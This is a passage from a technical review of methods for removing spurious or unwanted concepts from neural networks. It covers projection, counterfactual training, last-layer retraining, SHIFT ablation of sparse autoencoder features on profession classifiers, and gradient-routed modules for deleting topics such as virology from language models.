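The estimates in the table come from a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Goyal and colleagues' version also receives the class and the concept as inputs. They draw a random code, use it to generate one image with the cue and one without, and compare the classifier's scores. The estimates are within about 0.06 of the true values.

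A variant starts from a real image, generates its counterpart with the cue changed, and compares the two. It can be used to study particular images, but it was less reliable. For the most biased bars it gave 0.30 instead of 0.58, and for the version with 99% and 50% red bars it gave 0.04 instead of 0.39. On the digits, both estimates were within 0.005 of the truth.

The autoencoder learns from the same biased images as the classifier, so its version of a concept can include whatever tends to appear with it. For instance, it might add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. The class itself, treated as a concept, should have a large effect, and a random label should have none. On the digits, the class had an effect of 0.152 out of a possible 0.2, and the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check would discredit the estimates, though they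 could still be wrong after passing both.

Another test used photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell women from men and the concept was blonde hair. These photographs have no exact counterfactuals, so the standard was another image generator, StarGAN. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, StarGAN gave an effect of 0.52, the two autoencoder estimates were 0.59 and 0.51, and the difference in conditional means was 0.75. The agreement between the autoencoder estimates and StarGAN is encouraging, but generators can share the same errors.

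### Projection and counterfactual training on the same encoder

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, compared projection with training on generated counterfactuals. In both cases the classifier was a linear layer on a frozen encoder.

In the Square task, the classifier has to judge the brightness of a small square, and the planted cue is the brightness of the background. In CelebA-Blond, it has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the cue is the person's sex. The cue matches the label in 98% of the training images, but the 1,000 test images are balanced. The encoder for CelebA-Blond is CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. The encoder for Square is a smaller network trained to report the position and brightness of the square and the brightness of the background.

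The measure of success is *Gain*. Let G be the average of the classifier's accuracies on the four combinations of label and cue, each counted equally. Then

Gain = 100 · (G_after − G_before) / (1 − G_before).

A Gain of 100 means the corrected classifier makes no errors. Because Gain is relative to the number of errors before correction, it can be large even when accuracy barely changes. In another experiment in the paper, a Gain of 21.6 corresponds to an increase in accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%.

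For projection, Bender and colleagues removed the cue's direction from the encoder's output and retrained the linear layer. This gives the ablated model after refitting. The alternative, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, works as follows:

1. Encode an image and move its representation along one concept's direction, towards the classifier's decision boundary. The size of the step comes from the range of values in real images.
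2. Have an image generator turn the edited representation back into a picture, keeping details such as pose and layout from the original.
3. Keep the picture if it looks like the training images and the classifier, which was right about the original, now changes its answer.
4. Ask a "teacher", here a classifier trained without the bias, whether the feature that defines the label has changed. If it has, discard the picture. Otherwise, add the picture to the training data with the original label.
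5. Train the classifier further on the original and added images.

Counterfactual training is counterfactual augmentation restricted to images that fool the current classifier. It reached a Gain of 84.7 on Square, compared with 53.4 for projection, and 70.6 on CelebA-Blond, compared with 22.6. Each figure comes from a single run. But when Bender and colleagues repeated counterfactual training four times with a different kind of classifier, the results varied by only about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 31 and 48 points.

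The experiment compares an internal edit plus refitting to training on changed data. It doesn't include a classifier trained on balanced photographs, so we can't tell how close either method comes to matching one.

### Why projection did worse

Bender and colleagues attribute the gap to redundancy. They argue that a foundation model such as CLIP encodes a concept along several directions, so removing one leaves the others. Training on counterfactual images makes the classifier ignore the concept wherever the encoder represents it.

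The linear model of the biographies shows how this could happen. Suppose it has one core feature and two copies of the concept feature with independent noise, and the correlation between gender and profession is again 0.8. Least squares then gives the core feature a weight of 0.301 and each copy 0.248, so flipping gender moves the score by 0.99. Ablating one copy halves the effect to 0.50, but refitting on the biased data raises the weight on the remaining copy to 0.430 and the effect to 0.86.

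Editing a picture avoids this problem if the generator produces a convincing picture of a person of the other sex. The edit changes one direction, but the classifier learns from the finished picture, which goes through the encoder again. A convincing picture therefore changes every direction that encodes sex.

Bender and colleagues don't test this explanation. They could have trained new classifiers to detect the cue after projection, or projected out more directions to see whether the gap closed. The gap has at least two other possible explanations.

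One is that the projection may have removed the wrong direction. They fitted perpendicular directions to the annotated concepts using the biased training images. Suppose one coordinate of the representation is Y, the hair colour, and the other is 2A, where A is the person's sex. Both Y and A are 1 or −1, and they agree in 98% of images, so their correlation is 0.96. The best-fitting perpendicular directions are then about 18° away from the true ones. Projecting out the supposed direction of sex leaves

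0.95·Y + 0.61·A,

which still depends heavily on sex, although the concept has only one direction and nothing is redundant. With balanced images, the fitted directions would be exactly right.

Counterfactual training also received more information than projection. Its teacher had learned the task without the bias and judged every generated picture, whereas projection had only the concept annotations. The teacher's contribution can be large. In experiments that corrected a whole image network instead of a linear layer, Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with a single human judgement per direction. Gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9 on CelebA-Blond but barely changed on Square.

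The quality of the pictures also matters. An older generator that changed hair colour, sex and make-up together achieved an average Gain of 5.0 on CelebA-Blond, compared with 35.5 for the newer generator with the same kind of network. If hair colour changes along with sex, the classifier can't learn from the picture which of the two to ignore.

### Neurons that respond to absence

A network can also encode the same concept with opposite signs. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron *encodes the absence* of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activity. Such a neuron needs a negative connection from something that detects the concept and a source of positive activity, such as a constant.

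Suppose a classifier of skin lesions has two neurons that respond to a coloured sticking plaster. Neuron p is 1 when there is a plaster and 0 otherwise, while n is 1 − p. The score for "benign" is p − n plus the evidence from the lesion, so a plaster raises the score by 2. A researcher who looks for neurons that respond strongly to plasters will find p and set it to zero, but a plaster will still raise the score by 1 because of n.

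Zeroing n causes the same problem as zero ablation in the pronoun-only network, where 0 was the value for men. Here n is 0 when the image has a plaster, so if n were the only neuron carrying the cue, zeroing it would make the network treat every image as if it had a plaster. Hesse and colleagues don't zero any neurons, but this follows from their definition.

Their experiments suggest that such neurons are common. For each channel in the last layer of an image network, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, the average activity fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with random patches and to 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the channel least. The chosen patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19 and in 2,036 of the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50.

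Pasting eight of these patches into images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly changed 84% of its predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of this effect probably comes from the new objects in the patches. When Hesse and colleagues allowed the patches only to lower activity, they changed 8.2% of predictions, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

Pasting a patch only approximates changing the concept, because the patch brings other content with it. Hesse and colleagues controlled how the images were made in two tasks, so they could compare pasting a patch with adding the concept the way the data-generating program does. In a toy task about green pixels, both methods lowered the activity of the relevant output from 0.22 to −0.11. In the lesion task, adding a plaster the program's way lowered the activity from −0.06 to −0.73, while pasting a patch lowered it to −0.98, overstating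 the drop by more than a third.

### Removing the plaster from a lesion classifier

The lesion task is based on real photographs in which plasters appear only next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues made an artificial version where every benign training image has a plaster and no malignant one does. They then tried to remove the bias with a penalty during training. The usual penalty applies to pixels of the plaster that contribute to the score for the correct class. They added a second one for contributions to the other class, since a plaster may also count *against* "malignant". The accuracies were:

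| Training | Plasters on benign lesions | No plasters | Plasters on malignant lesions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased images, no penalty | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Biased images, usual penalty | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Biased images, both penalties | 89% | 81% | 59% |
| Images without plasters | – | 81% | – |

With both penalties, the classifier recognises 88% of malignant lesions without a plaster but only 43% of those with one, so it still relies on the plaster. Hesse and colleagues conclude from the equal accuracies in the middle column that the two penalties remove the bias, but these figures from the other columns don't support that.

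Even on images without plasters, the two models make different mistakes. The penalised model correctly classifies 74% of benign lesions and 88% of malignant ones, while the model trained without plasters correctly classifies 84% and 77%. Hesse and colleagues also chose the penalty strength based on accuracy on unbiased images, which makes it easier for the two models to reach equal accuracy.

### What retraining the last layer can recover

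Corrections that leave the encoder unchanged work only if the encoder has already learned the core features, as it had in the bird classifiers in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. A network trained only on images with these matching backgrounds still correctly classified at least 94% of each kind of bird on plain grey backgrounds.

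The paper's remedy is to discard the last layer and train a new one on a small dataset in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. The next table compares the worst-group accuracy with that of a network trained entirely on a balanced subset of the original data, one version of the debiased-data model:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer, balanced data | Whole network, balanced subset |
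| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 89.1% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 68.9% |

Replacing the last layer worked better than training on balanced data from the start. A likely reason is that balancing discards many examples. The rarest combination in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, so a balanced subset has at most 224 images, while the biased encoder was trained on nearly 4,800.

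The result was the reverse for a preference that ordinary training creates without a planted cue. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs tend to recognise objects by texture. When shape and texture point to different objects, a standard network follows shape 21% of the time. Training a new last layer on images without the original textures raised this to 34%, and training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. The paper also reports a failure with composite images of a digit and a vehicle. The encoder didn't learn the vehicle well when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the vehicle was much harder to recognise.

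### Later limits of last-layer retraining

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on the real photographs of skin lesions. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a plaster rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign ones without a plaster fell from 94% to 78%. The new layer ignored neurons that responded only to plasters, but it kept some that responded to the lesion when there was no plaster and to the plaster when there was one. Retraining the last layer can't separate the two kinds of information in such a mixed feature. Le and colleagues identified these neurons from maps of their activity and caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

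Their balanced dataset may also have introduced a new cue. No real malignant lesion had a plaster, so they pasted plasters onto images of some. A pasted plaster was therefore a reliable sign of malignancy, and the retrained classifier recognised 99% of the malignant lesions that had one. Datasets that use edited images to supply missing combinations need to be checked for new cues like this.

Retraining the last layer had sometimes helped even without a balanced dataset, which suggested that refitting was useful in itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) examined why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their experiments didn't support their first hypothesis, that ordinary training collapses each class's representations to a single point and fresh data avoid this. When the new data were as unbalanced as the old, retraining brought no improvement. Methods that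 seemed to work without balancing the groups in fact balanced them indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the change in the data. This matters for ablation because refitting on the original biased data lacks that benefit.

Bender and colleagues also tested last-layer retraining, this time with networks that learned the encoder from the biased images. Its Gain was 2.0 on Square and 0.0 on telling crocodiles from lizards in different surroundings, compared with 80.1 and 16.3 for counterfactual training. They attribute the weak results of methods that reweight groups to the small number of counterexamples in the training data. An encoder that had barely learned the core features would produce the same result.

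As a compromise, *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) retrains both the last layer and the step that combines features from different parts of an image, so the network can give less weight to regions that contain the cue before it merges them. The method gave further improvements when the encoder was trained with a procedure designed to learn better features under spurious correlations.

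## Profession classifiers on biographies: ablation against training on balanced data

Retraining the last layer of an image classifier works best with examples that break the correlation, but the dataset of female nurses and male professors has none. *Sparse Feature Circuits* proposes a method for such cases, called SHIFT, and compares the resulting classifier with one trained on balanced biographies. In SHIFT, a person inspects the internal features behind the classifier's predictions and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. The features come from sparse autoencoders because people must be able to interpret them.

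### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Let x be the vector of activations at one place in a language model. A sparse autoencoder writes it as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε.

Each direction v_i, called a feature, has length 1. Its activity f_i depends on x and is never negative, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the sum fails to capture. Training minimises

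‖ε‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

over a large amount of ordinary text. The second term penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. The training uses no labels, and researchers find out only afterwards what each feature responds to.

For Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, the researchers trained autoencoders on the word embeddings and at three places in each layer. Each autoencoder turns a vector of 512 numbers into 32,768 features. Zeroing feature i subtracts f_i·v_i from x and leaves the rest, including ε, unchanged. An earlier version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that ε accounts for 1–15% of the variance in x, so some information about a concept could remain after ablating every feature that carries it.

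### The SHIFT procedure

The researchers drew two sets of biographies. The *ambiguous* set contains only female nurses and male professors, and the *balanced* set contains equal numbers of all four combinations. SHIFT then works like this:

1. Run the ambiguous biographies through the frozen language model, average a late layer's activations over the words of each biography, and train a linear classifier on these averages.
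2. Estimate each feature's indirect effect on the classifier's loss, −log P(correct profession). The effect is the loss with the feature set to zero minus the original loss. If zeroing a feature lowers the probability of the correct profession from 90% to 60%, for example, the effect is log(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41.
3. Keep the features whose average effect exceeds a threshold. For Pythia-70M there were 67.
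4. Have a person judge whether each of these features is relevant to the task.
5. Set the irrelevant ones to zero. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
6. Optionally, refit the linear classifier on the ambiguous set with the ablation in place.

Measuring each effect exactly would take a separate run for each feature, so the researchers approximate it. They multiply the change in the feature's activity by the average gradient of the loss at ten points between the original value and zero.

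In step 4, the person looks at the passages from a general text corpus where the feature is most active and at the words it makes more likely. The researchers ablated one feature because it responds to female-related words in women's biographies and makes "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responds to "nurse" and "RN". SHIFT uses no labels from the balanced set, and nobody has to know in advance that gender is the problem.

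### Results on balanced biographies

The researchers tested SHIFT on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-2B, they ablated 43 of 46 features. In the table, "profession" is accuracy on the balanced set. "Gender" is the share of biographies in which the classifier labels a woman a nurse or a man a professor, so 50% means no overall tendency to follow gender. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. All figures are percentages.

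| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Ablated and refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
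| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |

A natural summary of each version is the share of the gap between the original and balanced-data classifiers that it closes. For Pythia, ablation closes (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 86%, of the gap in profession accuracy.

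| Share of the gap closed | Ablated | Ablated and refitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, profession | 86% | 100% |
| Pythia, worst group | 76% | 96% |
| Gemma, profession | 30% | 100% |
| Gemma, worst group | 42% | 100% |

Refitting helps because the gender features are held constant, so the classifier has to rely on the words about work. The same happens in the linear model with an isolated concept.

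For Gemma, ablation also seems to have moved the scores towards one profession. The table implies that male nurses and female professors together averaged about 74.5% accuracy after ablation. Since the worst group had 50%, the other must have had about 99%. Remaining gender bias would have lowered both accuracies, whereas zero ablation can push every score in the same direction, as it did in the pronoun-only network. Refitting can correct this shift.

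The size of the gap depends partly on which layer of Gemma the researchers chose. Classifiers from many layers did equally well on the ambiguous set, so the researchers picked the layer whose classifier did worst on the balanced set, to leave the most room for improvement.

### Neurons, keywords and human judgement

When the researchers tried SHIFT with neurons instead of autoencoder features, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. They therefore used the balanced set to choose the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, which gave the neuron version an advantage. Ablating 55 neurons in Pythia still left the classifier strongly dependent on gender, and ablating 43 in Gemma made the classifier worse than before. They found that the neurons with the most influence on predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession.

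The concept bottleneck instead specifies what the classifier may use. The researchers chose 20 keywords related to the task, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and measured how similar each biography's representation was to each keyword's. They then trained a classifier on these 20 similarities. On Gemma, but not on Pythia, it beat SHIFT without refitting. SHIFT with refitting beat it on both models.

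SHIFT worked nearly as well when a person chose the features as when they were chosen with balanced data. Human choice gave the same profession accuracy on Pythia and slightly lower accuracy on Gemma, but it did better on Pythia's worst group. The features were also fairly easy to interpret. People rated the 30 most influential ones at 81.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the features harder to judge. In Gemma, the study's researchers couldn't interpret features that respond mainly to the marker at the start of each text, so they left these alone even though they can have large effects.

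### Deleting the gendered words instead

The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy to show what SHIFT can do. Ten of the 55 features ablated in Pythia came from the word embeddings, which represent each word before the model combines it with others. Ablating only these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, nearly as good as ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

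The post also tested a simple data intervention, deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and training a classifier on the ambiguous set. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia, this classifier reached 93.7% for profession and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT after refitting. With activations from layer 4, which SHIFT used, it reached only 86.5% for profession. The choice of layer therefore affects the results, and the post's comparison doesn't show which method is better at the same layer.

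These results help explain why SHIFT matched training on balanced data so well. If a few kinds of words carry most of the usable information about gender, the concept is close to isolated, and the linear model predicts that ablation and refitting will be enough. If gender also affected many ordinary words, deleting pronouns or ablating their features would fall short, as surface-only augmentation does. SHIFT still has one advantage over deleting words, because a person can discover unexpected cues among the features instead of having to know in advance which words to delete.

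### A benchmark score built on the gap

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the comparison into a test of autoencoders. Their score is the share of the gap that ablation closes without refitting:

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original).

All three accuracies are measured on the balanced set. A score of 0 means the ablation did not change accuracy, and a score of 1 means the ablated classifier was as accurate as the one trained directly on the intended concept.

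To make the test automatic, they replaced the person who judges the features. In one version, a language model does this job. Its agreement with human ratings, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other version trains a second classifier to predict gender and ranks each feature by

(v_i · w) · (average activity for women − average activity for men),

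where w contains that classifier's weights. This ranking needs examples that break the pattern, because gender and profession have identical labels in the ambiguous set.

The score also made it easy to compare where to ablate features. In Pythia, ablating features in the embeddings and all five layers that feed the classifier gave 88% accuracy, while ablating features in a single autoencoder of a newer type at the classifier's own layer gave 90%.

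With Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on female nurses and male professors unexpectedly learned mostly the profession, with 86% accuracy for profession and 64% for gender on the balanced set. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task and ablated profession to make the classifier better at gender. Gender accuracy rose to 83% and profession accuracy fell to 65%. They found that batch size and learning rate affected which concept a classifier relied on. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, classifiers on the same language model relied mostly on gender. The training labels match both concepts, so small differences in training can determine which one a classifier learns.

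*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made the score one of eight standard measures and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders, usually ablating 20 features. Matryoshka autoencoders scored best. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later used the score on Bias in Bios to test combinations of several autoencoders.

The score is easy to misread if the accuracies come from different data. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a classifier's accuracy on biased data is 95% before ablation and 80% after, while the best possible accuracy on unbiased data is 75%. The formula then gives (80 − 95)/(75 − 95) = 0.75, even though ablation made the classifier less accurate. If all three accuracies are measured on balanced data, a positive score means that ablation improved accuracy, provided the classifier trained on balanced data is more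 accurate than the original.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concludes that nobody should use the score to evaluate autoencoders. With 500 features ablated, the score fell as the autoencoders trained for longer, as if training made them worse. With 10, it fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. Among autoencoders Chanin trained on artificial data whose true features were known, the better ones tended to score lower when many features were ablated. The score also varies by chance. One widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.17 with 10 features ablated and 0.35 with 500. For a single test of each to tell two autoencoders apart, their scores would have to differ by about 0.03 with 10 features ablated or 0.09 with 500.

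This criticism concerns the use of the score to rank autoencoders and doesn't undermine the accuracies in the SHIFT experiment. However, the low scores show that closing 86% of the gap by ablation alone is unusual.

### Specialised autoencoders and faster selection

An autoencoder trained on general text may lack features for concepts that are rare there. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, therefore trained Pythia's autoencoders further on 8 million tokens of text resembling five sample biographies. The compressed versions in their results keep only an eighth of the features, to imitate an autoencoder that misses many concepts:

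| Autoencoder | Profession | Gender | Worst | Profession, refitted | Gender, refitted | Worst, refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 51.9 | 89.5 |
| General, compressed | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, compressed | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 | 93.2 | 52.1 | 88.5 |

The compressed general autoencoder's features captured too little of the gender information, so the classifier still followed gender for 68% of people after ablation. Refitting on the ambiguous set did not change this, because gender still predicted the labels perfectly in that set.

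The gain of 12.5 points for the worst group should be treated with some caution. Muhamed and colleagues chose the features using labels from the balanced set, and used profession accuracy on held-out data to decide how many to ablate. Their figures for the general autoencoder are identical to those in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where a person chose the features, so some of the gain may come from this difference in selection. The figures for the specialised autoencoder are also slightly inconsistent. With groups of equal size, 90.2% for profession and 53.4% for gender imply an average of 86.8% for male nurses and female professors, so the worst group can't have reached 88.5%. In any case, the advantage shrinks to half a point after refitting.

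CircuitLasso, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, speeds up the search for influential features. It predicts the profession from the features of a single layer by a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. A person then looks through the features with the largest coefficients and picks out those related to gender. For Gemma-2-9B, the search took 107 seconds instead of SHIFT's 908, not counting the person's time. The table gives profession accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy:

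| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT, refitted | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso, refitted | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

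Both methods need refitting in the Gemma models, where ablation alone leaves more than half of the gap in profession accuracy remaining. The concept bottleneck, which requires no ablation, also did well on Gemma-2-9B, with 94.7% and 91.5%.

On Gemma-2-9B, refitted CircuitLasso closes 105% of the gap in profession accuracy. A share above 100% means the ablated classifier is more accurate than the one it was supposed to match, so beyond that point a higher share is a worse match.

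### Agreement on individual biographies

None of these studies reports how often the ablated classifier and the balanced-data classifier give the same answer for the same biography. But the published accuracies do put limits on it. For female nurses and male professors, an answer that is right about profession also follows gender. For male nurses and female professors, exactly one of the two is true. If P is the profession accuracy and G the gender figure, both in percent, the accuracy is therefore P + G − 50 for people who fit the pattern and P − G + 50 for those who break it. For Pythia this gives:

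| Classifier | Female nurses and male professors | Male nurses and female professors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Ablated | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Ablated and refitted | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The last two classifiers have almost the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes. The refitted one is still 4 points more accurate on people who fit the pattern than on people who don't, while the balanced-data classifier is about 1 point less accurate on people who fit it. Some gender information probably survived the ablation, perhaps in features the researchers kept or in the autoencoders' errors.

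The differences within each column imply that the two classifiers disagree on at least about 2.6% of the biographies. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on about 13.9%. Equal accuracy is compatible with any rate in this range. One could easily find the actual rate by comparing the two classifiers' answers on every biography in the balanced set. One could also train the balanced-data classifier several times on different samples and count how often those versions disagree with each other. If they disagreed as often as the original two classifiers do, the ablated classifier would be as good a match as one could expect.

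### Bias from pretraining

Every classifier in these comparisons uses the same pretrained encoder, and "training on balanced data" here means training only a linear layer on balanced biographies. The encoder learned its representations from ordinary text, in which gender and profession are correlated. GPT-2's stereotyped pronouns show that a model can learn this correlation from such text.

Training the final layer on balanced data doesn't necessarily remove such a bias. CausaLM's mood classifiers still responded to gender after training on balanced data, which Feder and colleagues attributed to BERT itself. For the profession classifiers, a gender figure close to 50% rules out an overall tendency to follow gender, but swapping the names and pronouns in a biography could still change individual predictions. The balanced-data classifier may also use gender to correct a mixed feature, as the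 balanced-data classifier in the linear model did, which a classifier with its gender features ablated can't do.

Muhamed and colleagues warn that their autoencoders may also pick up biases from the language model and its training data, and possibly amplify them. The penalty on activity is one way this could happen. Suppose the model represents nursing and womanhood as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a female nurse has the activation v_nurse + v_woman. Two separate features would each have an activity of 1, so the penalty would be 2λ. A single "female nurse" feature halfway between them could represent the same activation with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If most nurses in the text are women, the penalty favors the combined feature. Ablating that feature also removes information about nursing, but keeping it leaves gender in the classifier.

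*SAEBench* describes a related problem called *feature absorption*. When one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", the autoencoder may learn a mammal feature that doesn't activate for pigs, because the pig feature already covers them. By analogy, a feature for women could fail to activate for nurses. Ablating it would then remove gender from every biography except those of nurses.

Such problems seem to have been small for nurses and professors, where the refitted classifiers come within a few points of the balanced-data ones for every group reported. But comparing them wouldn't reveal a bias that both classifiers get from the encoder. Detecting that bias would require a language model pretrained on text in which gender and profession are independent, and none of these studies trained one.

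## Networks trained so that deleting a part equals leaving data out

When the unwanted concept is a topic, such as virology, instead of a property like gender, researchers have pretrained language models on data with that topic filtered out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) proposes this filtering as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model as they like, but if it was never trained on a topic, it has no hidden knowledge of that topic for them to uncover.

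Filtering a topic out of the training data withholds it from every user, though. Virology helps people develop vaccines, but it could also help someone make a weapon. A developer who wants to offer virology capabilities only to a vetted laboratory has to pretrain two models, one with the virology data and one without, and more topics require more models. Three related methods avoid this by training a single network so that deleting part of it approximates leaving out a topic's data. Researchers choose that part before training and control what it learns, whereas in ordinary networks, such as the profession classifiers, they have to train the network first and then find the part that carries a concept.

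### Which weights learn from which text

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text and then working backwards from its error. This backward pass computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply parts of the gradient by numbers that depend on the text. Let v be one step of the network's calculation, and g(v) the routed derivative of the loss with respect to v. For a text z,

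g(v) = Σ_u a(v, u, z) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where the sum covers every step u that v feeds into. Setting every a to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks learning through that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so the network can use all its weights to predict a text but learn from it in only some of them.

In their largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the rest of the network depended on them. After a short repair on ordinary text and a little retraining on virology, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on ordinary text, so the removal was selective only after the repair. The experiment did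 not include a model trained on filtered data for comparison.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called *selective gradient masking*. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted topic and apply these rules:

| Training text | Reserved weights in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as the topic | active | reserved weights only |
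| Labelled as something else | set to zero | all other weights |
| Unlabelled | active | all weights |

The second rule trains the network to work without the reserved part, which should make a later repair unnecessary.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several topics with *gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM. Each layer has a large block of neurons, the core, and one small module for each topic. The block's output is

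core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …,

where h is the input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Two probabilities control the training:

- General text always trains the core. With probability p_cr, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too.
- Text on a topic runs through the core and that topic's module. The module always learns from it, while the core learns from it only with probability p_as.

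The other shared weights, such as those of the attention heads, follow the same rules as the core.

### When the match is exact

Suppose both probabilities are zero. The shared weights then change only on general text, with every module off, so each update depends only on the current shared weights and the text. If a second network starts with the same shared weights and is trained on the same general texts in the same order, but never on the topics, it gets the same update at every step. Deleting the modules from the first network therefore leaves exactly the weights of this second network, which is the filtered model.

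The argument holds only if the step sizes also match and topic text doesn't affect the shared weights through the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. Optimizers usually keep running averages of past gradients, and Roland and colleagues use a separate optimizer for each set of weights.

In mediation terms, the cause is the presence of the topic's text in the training data. That text can affect the output only through the module's weights, so ablating the module removes the whole effect. The match meets the strictest standard, equal internals, without the conditions that the linear classifier needed. But it requires correct labels during training, and it doesn't cover what the core learns about the topic from general text.

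A simpler method with the same property is to train a model on general text, freeze it, and then, for each topic, train a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's existing layers. Deleting the adapters restores the model as it was before training on the topics. Roland and colleagues use this method as a baseline, which is demanding because it matches a filtered model exactly by construction, apart from the computing time used to train the adapters.

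GRAM trades exactness for a better model. In tests, Roland and colleagues let the core learn from 30% or 50% of topic batches and switched on a random module for 50% or 20% of general batches. The topic's data can then also influence the output through the core, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

### Measuring the gap in training time

Loss is hard to interpret by itself, because each further reduction takes more training than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into training time. They train a baseline, an ordinary model, on all the data, and fit a curve for each topic to its loss after s steps:

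L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−b).

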